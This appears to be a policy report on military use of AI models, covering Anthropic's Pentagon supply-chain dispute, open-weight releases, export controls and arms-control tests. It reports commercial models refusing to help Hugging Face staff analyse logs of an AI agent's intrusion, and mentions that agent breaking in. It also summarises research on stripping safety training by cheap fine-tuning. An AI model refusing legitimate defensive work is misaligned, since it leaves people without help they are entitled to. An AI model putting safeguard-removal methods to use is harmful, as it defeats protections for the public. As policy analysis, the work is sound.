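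Google later moved back towards military work. In December 2022 it shared a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it deleted the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security.

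Google's pledge lasted less than seven years and may well have kept the company out of some weapons work during that time. But Google had made the pledge only to itself, so it didn't need anyone's permission to drop it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic wanted to keep the department as a customer and relaxed some of its usual terms for national security work, but it still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

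Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, based on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

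On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Unlike a cancelled contract, the label also stops other companies from using Claude on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk.

The department cited as reasons Anthropic's refusal, its ability to change the model's weights and guardrails, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The department said the question raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. According to Lawfare, the government argued in a parallel case that hidden guardrails could endanger soldiers and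 civilians.

Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Its lawyer told the appeals court that a government unhappy with Claude could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The lawyer added that the supply-risk label usually applies to companies from hostile countries.

Both sides have a point. An army can't plan an operation around software that might refuse an order halfway through, and voters can't remove Anthropic's management as they can a government. Yet Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract, and the Pentagon could have protected itself by choosing another supplier. The worry that a supplier might change its model also applies to every closed model, including Claude's replacement, because even a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" still trains the next version.

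Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Section 3252, on military procurement | Blocks the designation for the time being |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit, Washington | Supply chain security act of 2018 | Declines to pause the designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Section 3252 | Sets the designation aside |
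| 25 September | D.C. Circuit, Washington | Supply chain security act of 2018 | Upholds the designation, 2–1 |

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. It covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a kill switch was not decisive, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and the department can't keep using old versions forever.

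Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so Henderson read it as covering only deliberate subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Henderson also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, because the definition in section 3252 is narrower. They differ more over free speech, since the California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, whereas the D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion it reviewed to the refusal of the contract term.

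On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists the case as ongoing in November. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

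Within about a day of the February deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The 180 days allowed for removing the previous supplier's models suggest that the transition would take several months. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The dispute may therefore have been more about who decides whether a use is acceptable than about those two uses.

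Anthropic's refusal kept Claude from being used in those two ways, but there is no public evidence that it stopped the Pentagon from using another model in the same ways. The punishment also gives the next company more reason not to refuse. Some employees of OpenAI and Google seem to have recognized this, since they filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. A joint refusal by all the leading developers would have been much harder to work around, though the Pentagon could still have used open-weight models.

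### Why an open-weight developer cannot refuse

A developer's power to refuse depends on where its model runs. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can close a customer's account. If it installs a closed model on the customer's servers without a kill switch, it has to rely on the contract, the behaviour it trained into the model and its control over the next version. If it publishes the weights, an army can use them without signing a contract and can train away any behaviour it doesn't want. Hegseth would not have needed Anthropic's agreement if the company had published Claude's weights.

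Commey describes a US national security memorandum of June 2026 that requires agencies to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling or substantially changing mission systems. It also allows agencies to adapt open-source systems when ordinary commercial access doesn't suit the mission. An agency can meet the first requirement most directly by holding a model's weights itself. A closed developer that refuses military customers may therefore push them towards open-weight models, whose developers can't refuse them access.

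A military unit could get round a commercial model's refusal by switching to an open-weight model, as staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, did after an AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026. They first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis. Commey cautions that one incident doesn't show how often commercial models refuse such requests.

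A developer that has released an open-weight model can still withhold the next one. An army using the released model would then have to train its copy further or fall behind, unless another developer kept releasing new models.

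## Safeguards, licences and export rules on model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't choose who uses them, but it can try to train the model to resist misuse, or license it on condition that nobody uses it for war. Its government can also restrict where the weights go. So far, these measures have done little to stop an army that wants to use an open-weight model. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising for rare scientific knowledge, but it hardly affects ordinary military work. The United States wrote an export control for model weights in 2025 that exempted published ones, and repealed it in November 2026 without ever enforcing it.

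### Removing refusals

Removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning takes little data, time or money. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites experiments in which Qi and colleagues broke a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough. Developers can also supply separate filters that check users' questions and the model's answers, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave them out.

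Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to remove the safeguards themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the hosting site Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards removed. These include hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

An army might also remove a model's refusals without meaning to. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on field manuals may therefore end up with one that refuses less.

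Gomes objects that open-weight models are being singled out. Qi's attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. That is a fair point about the weakness of safety training, but OpenAI can inspect the examples a customer uploads and close the account, which a developer cannot do when users fine-tune downloaded weights on their own computers. Spotting disguised harmful examples is still an unsolved problem, however.

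Refusals also hinder armies less than they hinder terrorists, because few models would refuse to translate a radio message or summarise a patrol report. Refusals would matter more in cyber operations, but the leading open-weight models hardly ever refuse such tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in government tests, and its successor K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks its testers set.

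### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In one approach, the developer simulates an attacker during training by repeatedly fine-tuning the model on harmful examples, and adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning has less effect. In another, called "unlearning", the developer trains a finished model further to remove information about a subject.

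*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), is the best review of this work. It measures resistance partly in steps, each of which is a single update of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples. Ordinary safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps. Developers of special defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of model, the best last only several hundred steps.

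Those two results may be closer than they look, because one is measured in training steps and the other in examples. If each step uses 32 examples, 10,000 examples make only about 310 steps. Both results are small by military standards. At the same 32 examples a step, a single pass through ChatBIT's 100,000 dialogues would take about 3,100 steps, and the US Army's three passes through 800,000 examples would take 75,000. Tampering defences protect particular subjects, so training on Army doctrine might never be affected by them. But a laboratory that can manage a project of this size can also carry out a longer attack.

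Models whose safeguards survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to lose general knowledge and fluency, which gives developers a commercial reason not to use such safeguards. Some researchers have proposed teaching models false information about dangerous procedures instead, but this information often doesn't carry over to related questions.

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make doing so burdensome. They doubt that anybody has achieved this yet, since an attack of several thousand fine-tuning steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a better defence raised the cost of a $20 attack a hundredfold, to $2,000, it would deter many hobbyists and perhaps a few small armed groups, but not a defence ministry.

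### Filtering what a model learns

If a model never learns about a subject, users cannot unlock that knowledge later. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, applied this idea by removing documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data and training models on the rest. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The resulting models knew much less about biological threats and withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning intended to teach them the subject.

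That is a large improvement on the several hundred steps that other defences survive. However, the lower figure comes from outside attackers, who usually find weaknesses that a method's inventors missed. O'Brien is also an author of the review. OpenAI tried a different filter on gpt-oss and found it ineffective, so the details of the method appear to matter a good deal.

Filtering also removes harmless material. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a million concern dangerous biology, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. It will delete 950 dangerous documents and almost 20,000 harmless ones, about 21 for each dangerous one. Because the dangerous subject is rare, the developer still loses only about 2 per cent of its data.

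A more serious weakness is that the user can put the missing knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could answer questions about biological threats fairly well when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. An unlearning method they tried blocked this, but fine-tuning easily undid its effect. A model without the background knowledge may be worse at finding the right paper, as human non-experts are, though Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

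### Weapons knowledge and ordinary military work

Developers cannot prevent most military uses by removing a small set of documents from the training data. A language model learns to summarise from news reports, minutes, encyclopaedias and almost all its other training text, so filtering out every example would leave no useful model. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science or engineering. Its effects have been much less durable for simple tendencies, such as toxic language, and for very narrow scientific topics. They regard hacking as an open question, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

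Vision models are even harder to safeguard by filtering training data. A detector that can find lorries for a self-driving car has already learned most of what it needs to find military lorries. Redmon's original YOLO is close to a natural experiment in such filtering, since its training images showed only everyday objects. This did not stop drone developers, who supplied their own pictures.

Filtering material out of a model's training data works best against attackers who can't supply that material themselves, so it is weakest against armies. A terrorist group might struggle to assemble enough good documents on pathogens, but an army at war photographs enemy vehicles every day. A state with a biological weapons programme has its own records and scientists, and doesn't depend on a public model for that knowledge. Filtering is still worth doing, mainly because of small groups, but developers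 shouldn't expect it to keep their models out of military headquarters or drones.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks, assuming that somebody else would do so after release.

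Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

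Zhang reads OpenAI's report as concluding that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities. Özcan and colleagues emphasise the report's other conclusion, that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than models people could already use. Both conclusions can be right if the added capability was small. OpenAI published the model. Comparable weights were already public, so withholding it would probably have denied attackers very little.

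A problem with this standard is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn each publish a model one point better than the last, no single release makes a substantial difference, but the best open-weight score rises by ten points. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

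These tests also look for particular dangers. According to Zhang, nearly all AI companies' published safety policies set thresholds for offensive hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that became much better at sorting intelligence reports or planning supply convoys would cross neither threshold. The policies leave out such uses partly because many people consider them legitimate, at least for their own side.

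A government could forbid the release of any model that failed the tests. Official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised that restricting open release would be one of the strongest safeguards available, but Zhang finds no clear mechanism for deciding when to do so. Such a rule would also require tests that can show a model is safe. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that present tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

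### Keeping part of the model back

A developer can keep more control by not releasing the weights in a fully usable form. It could split the model so that some layers run on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. It could lock the model to particular secure hardware. Or it could use homomorphic encryption, publishing the weights in encrypted form and keeping the only means of preparing inputs for them.

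Each of these methods has practical problems. When a language model is split between two computers, they have to exchange data for every token, which is slow, and an attacker can often reconstruct the missing layers if they are a small part of the model. Hardware locks need specialised machines that many developers can't afford. Homomorphic encryption currently works for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has roughly 100,000 times as many.

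If somebody solved these problems, armies would find the split and encrypted versions hard to use, since a drone under jamming or a computer on a classified network can't contact a developer's server. But civilian users who chose an open-weight model for its independence from the developer would lose that independence too. Casper and colleagues therefore treat such schemes mainly as steps towards full release, which let a developer watch how people use a model while it can still decide against releasing it in full.

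### What a licence can do

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama bans military uses, espionage, weapons development and work in the nuclear industry. In November 2024, days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta made an exception for US agencies and their contractors, moving from a general refusal of military work to siding with the United States. American forces could now use Llama openly, but Meta had almost no means of enforcing the ban against the PLA.

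To enforce a licence, a model's owner has to discover the breach, identify who committed it, and find a court that can order them to stop. A foreign army can obstruct each of these steps. It can run the model on a closed network, where outsiders won't see it. If researchers publish their work, as ChatBIT's developers did, the owner learns their names but still has to persuade a Chinese court to act against the Academy of Military Science. Even a judgment in Meta's favour wouldn't remove the copies already made. Özcan and colleagues take the episode to show that what people can technically do with the weights matters more than what the licence permits.

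Better ways to trace a model's origin would help with the first stage. Casper and colleagues describe methods that infer which model another was derived from using its weights alone, and watermarks that developers can build into the weights. A defence contractor in an allied country might hesitate to use Llama in breach of Meta's terms if a customer or competitor could prove it. These checks require a copy of the model, though, and the PLA won't provide one.

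European law has a similar gap. Gomes explains that under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a general-purpose model takes on a developer's legal duties only if the change is significant. Removing safeguards takes far too little computing to count as significant. The EU's revised product liability law may still make a company liable if it sells the altered model in Europe and causes harm. That gives commercial suppliers, but not foreign armies, a reason to be careful.

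Licences probably influence large companies with lawyers and reputations to protect, but only when the terms restrict use. The licence for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, permits any use, so an army unwilling to breach Meta's terms could download GLM-5.3 instead without breaching any licence.

### The January 2025 rule

Export rules carry penalties that model licences lack. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the first US export control on model weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a new export-control category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Exporters would need an export licence to send these weights abroad, with easier terms for eighteen close allies.

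The export control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 1,300 times the number used to pretrain LLaMA-13B, the base for ChatBIT. Epoch AI roughly estimates that even GPT-5 used only two-thirds of that threshold. So the rule would have exempted nearly every model known to have interested the PLA, and perhaps some of the best closed models.

Within that narrow class, BIS (2025) covered models trained abroad if the data centre used certain advanced chips that were themselves under US control. Under a note to the rule, a controlled model remained controlled after "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques", so nobody could avoid the rule by altering a copy. American cloud companies that helped a foreign customer train such a model were supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export it.

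BIS also required approved data centres abroad to keep controlled weights on machines that no other organisation used, and to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those machines. Any connection fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a model of 640 gigabytes, the size of GLM-5.3, that means any connection faster than about 41 kilobytes a second. Approved operators could fine-tune a controlled model with up to a quarter of the operations used to train it. A quarter of 10²⁶ operations is about 320 times the amount used to pretrain LLaMA-13B, so this limit would not have restricted ordinary military fine-tuning.

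None of these requirements applied to published weights. The data-centre conditions end with a statement that they do not "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* confirms that the new category itself excluded models whose weights are freely available. A company that kept its weights secret therefore had to protect them with guards and rate limits, but it could avoid these requirements by publishing the weights.

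Exempting open-weight models had some logic, though it looks absurd. A licence requirement can't retrieve weights that anybody can download, and few companies would give away a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid applying for a licence. The rule was meant to stop theft and quiet transfers of closed models. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, even if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, since there is little point in controlling a model when a better one is free to download.

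Under this second exemption, how long the rule covered a closed model depended on how far open-weight models lagged behind. If they trailed by four months, the rule would stop covering a closed model about four months after it appeared. The rule could have protected a temporary lead, but an open-weight developer could have legally shortened that protection by catching up faster.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

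On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. People often write that the administration rescinded the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the matter. Its *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concludes that the rule was still legally in force and that Commerce was acting as if it weren't.

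On 31 May 2026, BIS responded to confusion about the legal position on chips. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters still need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their offices elsewhere, because this requirement dates from 2023. The guidance doesn't mention model weights, but it suggests that the administration thought the chip controls were the part of the old policy worth keeping.

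Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule on remote access to chips, in force from 19 November, also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including category 4E091. BIS's official announcement (2026) discusses only chips and servers.

| Date | US action | Effect on published weights |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS creates a control on the weights of advanced closed models | None, because of the exemption |
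| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it won't enforce the rule | None |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS clarifies that older chip controls still apply | None directly |
| June 2026 | Commerce requires licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models | None |
| August 2026 | White House completes a voluntary review scheme for AI models | None, since it reportedly leaves them out |
| November 2026 | BIS repeals the control on weights and restricts remote use of chips | None directly |

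### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US administration showed how quickly it could restrict a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Reports linked the order to the discovery of a way round the models' safeguards that exposed their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later Commerce lifted the Mythos requirement for some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable returned to international users on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

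Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, says Commerce took a novel position by treating access to a model as an export. Until then, foreign customers' use of American software over the internet had generally not counted as an export. Lawyers still dispute this interpretation. If it stands, the government can apply export law to every closed model that runs on a company's servers.

A developer can't cut off users of an open-weight model by suspending a service, because there is no service to suspend. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. The developer is one such chokepoint before it publishes the weights.

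Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to encryption. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Programmers abroad could learn the methods from academic papers and free software, American companies complained about lost sales, and the government dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. The comparison works well for weights that are already public but less well for the next model, because a competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper but could not pretrain a leading language model. Few enough companies can do that for a government to watch them, if they are within its jurisdiction.

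### The dispute over Chinese open models

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. In the summer of 2026, some US officials suggested export controls and other restrictions against them in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American models. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described sanctions as "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

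According to Zhou Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese model developer on the Entity List over distillation. Organisations on that list need a licence to receive American goods. The government had turned to narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases, while companies worked on technical defences. Anthropic, for instance, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that helped them copy its models' reasoning. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* says the gap in the White House's review scheme may be a sign that the administration wants more American open models.

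A US ban on Chinese models would not affect the PLA, which can get them at home. It would protect American users from hidden flaws. It would also hurt the developers' business, which might slow their next releases, though limits on chips and distillation are more likely to do that. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers in November as under pressure from the new rule on remote computing and from American rivals blocking methods the developers had long relied on.

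Restrictions on American open models have drawn stronger objections. An article in Just Security argues that export controls would end open access, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, and would do little about foreign risks. Another Just Security article predicts that universities, start-ups and governments around the world would build on Chinese models instead. Both objections are persuasive while China keeps publishing its models, but they would be much weaker if the two countries restricted release together. They show only that one country gains little by abstaining, and publishing a dangerous model could still do harm.

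Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping export controls that fail and turning to the companies that provide access to models, which it says are often better placed to act. This is sensible advice for civilian misuse, because most people use open-weight models through a hosting company that can watch for abuse and close accounts, but an army that runs its own copy has no such provider.

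An article in Tech Policy Press calls bans on open models a terrible idea but argues against exempting their developers from a duty to reduce foreseeable risks. Such a duty could make tests like OpenAI's routine for American developers, but it would apply to Chinese developers only if they wanted to do business in the United States.

### Whether restriction hides military use

Some critics go further and argue that restrictions make matters worse by making use harder to monitor. Another Tech Policy Press article warns that broad export controls could push developers to friendlier countries and leave governments knowing less about where models go. Gomes makes the fullest case, arguing that people who can't get advanced models legitimately will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, and that officials will lose what little oversight they have.

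Most of his evidence shows that people evade controls on hardware and that office workers ignore rules about chatbots. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, or about 6,400 chips at $25,000 each. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools that their organisation had banned. Neither example shows what happens when a government restricts the release of weights.

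The argument that restrictions would reduce visibility is even weaker for military use, because outsiders can already see so little of it. The PLA has asked for models that run on networks with no internet access, where no foreign government could watch it use them under any policy. Most of what outsiders know comes from tenders, patents and papers. Restrictions could make the PLA more secretive about these, but its most sensitive projects probably never appeared in them.

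Gomes is more convincing about countries that can't train their own models. Restriction would leave them dependent on American or Chinese companies for access, and the June order showed how suddenly that access can end. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States kept the power to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Governments that fear losing access to AI might likewise pay for open-weight models that nobody can withdraw, which would undo some of the restriction.

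Gomes would rather leave the weights open and build oversight into the hardware, using chips that can verify what they are running. If governments do restrict models, he expects subsidised access to monitored computing to keep more users under observation. A hospital or university might well accept either kind of monitoring, but a foreign intelligence service would not.

### Whether China will restrict releases

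Beijing has more influence over the supply of open-weight models than Washington does. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means, though it has evidently decided not to so far. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", which many people took as an endorsement. Webster notes that Xi demanded security and controllability in the same speech, and thinks the government has not decided how to balance these with openness.

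Releasing model weights openly has helped China by putting Chinese models into products around the world, attracting investors and staff to start-ups, and undercutting American companies' prices. It also suits developers who are short of chips, because users who run a model themselves don't use the developer's computers.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, since the government already watches online activity closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. When he wrote in August, official tests still showed Chinese models well behind American ones at hacking, which might have explained Beijing's lack of concern. That explanation became harder to maintain in November, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. The government either accepted the release of a model with Mythos-level scores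 or didn't intervene in time. A serious attack inside China using a Chinese model could still lead the government to change the policy quickly.

A Chinese ban on publication would affect foreign armies more than the PLA, which could presumably still get the models from their developers. The effect would be gradual because K3.1 Pro would remain available. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 84 days behind K3.1 Pro in early December. At their present pace, American developers would match K3.1 Pro about twelve weeks later. After that, the armies of countries without a leading AI company would be using open-weight models roughly six months behind the best closed ones.

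## Controlling fine-tuning and military applications

Once a model's weights are public, governments can control the testing, purchase and use of a finished weapon much better than they can control fine-tuning, but mainly when the weapon belongs to their own forces. They have far less influence over rival states, and even less over armed groups.

### Four tests

How well anyone can control a step depends on four things. The first is how many actors can take it, since a regulator can watch ten companies but not ten million owners of graphics cards. The second is whether outsiders can see it, because they can't enforce a rule without knowing that somebody broke it. The third is whether they can tell a military version from a civilian one, since otherwise they have to restrict both or neither. The fourth is whether anybody has authority over the actor.

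The third test comes from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study why states have managed to limit some technologies with both civilian and military uses but not others. States that agree to limit a weapon need enough information to catch cheating, but every inspection may also reveal something useful to a rival. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology determine how hard it is to catch cheating without revealing too much.

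*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether manufacturers make the military and civilian versions differently, how people deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need more intrusive inspections. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector checking one thing can learn about many others, so states are less willing to let inspectors in.

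Rockets show how arms control can depend on whether military and civilian technology can be told apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspectors at both kinds of site, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

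War on the Rocks contrasts those silos with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building may contain valuable trade secrets. It adds that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks a standing inspection system partly for ordinary political reasons, such as disputes over export controls.

Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 technologies, some of them twice because they had changed over time. The worst combination for arms control was low distinguishability between military and civilian uses with high integration, which they call the "dead zone". It contained cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites. The Biological Weapons Convention was the only arms control agreement in this zone. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to distinguish, but the technology has few uses, so states could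 accept inspectors without exposing the rest of their armed forces.

They expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and recommend that states regulate what armies do rather than what they possess. The forecast is an extrapolation, because their study excluded AI and other technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve it. They also did the scoring themselves, knowing which negotiations had failed. Still, their reasoning fits fine-tuned models closely. The files look alike whatever the model is for, and hospitals, banks and armies all have them. An inspector who could question an army's intelligence model might also extract secrets from its training data that are unrelated to the agreement.

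The table applies the four tests to the later steps, with pretraining and release for comparison. The entries are rough judgements.

| Step | Who can take it? | Can outsiders see it? | Can they tell military from civilian? | Who has authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a leading model | A few developers | Partly, from data centres and chip orders | No | The developer's government |
| Releasing weights | The same developers | Yes | No | The developer and its government |
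| Collecting military data | Armies, contractors, volunteers | Seldom | Pictures of howitzers, yes; personal data, no | Whoever holds the data |
| Fine-tuning | Anyone with the weights and a chip or two | Almost never | No | The government of the place where it happens |
| Buying data-centre chips | Many buyers, few makers | Large orders | No | Exporting governments |
| Buying small chips for drones | Almost anyone | Mostly from wreckage | No | Exporting governments, until the first resale |
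| Testing a weapon | Armed forces and suppliers | Partly | Usually | The government buying it |
| Using it in combat | Armies and armed groups | Often, but afterwards | Yes | Commanders and courts |

Fine-tuning is harder to control than pretraining by the first two tests and no easier by the third. People who want to move control to "fine-tuning and application" are therefore grouping the least controllable step with some of the most controllable ones. At the application step, for example, a drone carrying a warhead is clearly military, even if its software was developed for a wildlife survey.

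### Personal and battlefield data

In *Mind the Gap*, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue for controls on data. They think officials worry too much about AI helping someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and too little about intelligence and targeting, for which armies already use it. Their main examples are three Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which relied on personal data and contributed to many civilian deaths in Gaza. These were not general-purpose models, but companies also train general-purpose models on personal information, which they collect from the web or buy from data brokers. Khlaaf and her co-authors fear that an enemy could use such a model to pick out people or groups.

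An enemy might recover a model's training data by asking the model for it or by attacking the model. One kind of attack tests whether a particular record was in the data, and another gets the model to reproduce the record. Neither requires the weights, so keeping a model closed does not remove the risk. Making the model "unlearn" a record can even expose that record, because the update gives an attacker clues about what the developer deleted.

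Khlaaf and colleagues want governments to consider keeping personal data out of commercial training sets. They also suggest export restrictions on data that supports military intelligence, surveillance or command systems. US munitions rules may already cover some of this data. A 2024 US executive order restricts bulk sales of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern". Khlaaf and colleagues would extend such limits to models trained on that data, which the order doesn't cover.

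Their examples suggest that the database matters more than the model. In one, somebody used a commercial face-recognition service to find web pages about a stranger and gave the pages to a language model, which worked out the person's name and job. The personal facts came from the search, so a model trained without any personal data could have done the same. Israel presumably had its own surveillance records for Gaza too. Restricting data brokers would therefore probably achieve more than removing personal data from training sets, at least against enemies without their own surveillance networks.

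Khlaaf and her co-authors go too far when they argue that the debate about publishing weights is futile because attackers can copy a closed model from its answers. In one of the studies they cite, researchers copied only part of a commercial language model, as the title indicates, whereas an army that downloads published weights gets the whole model.

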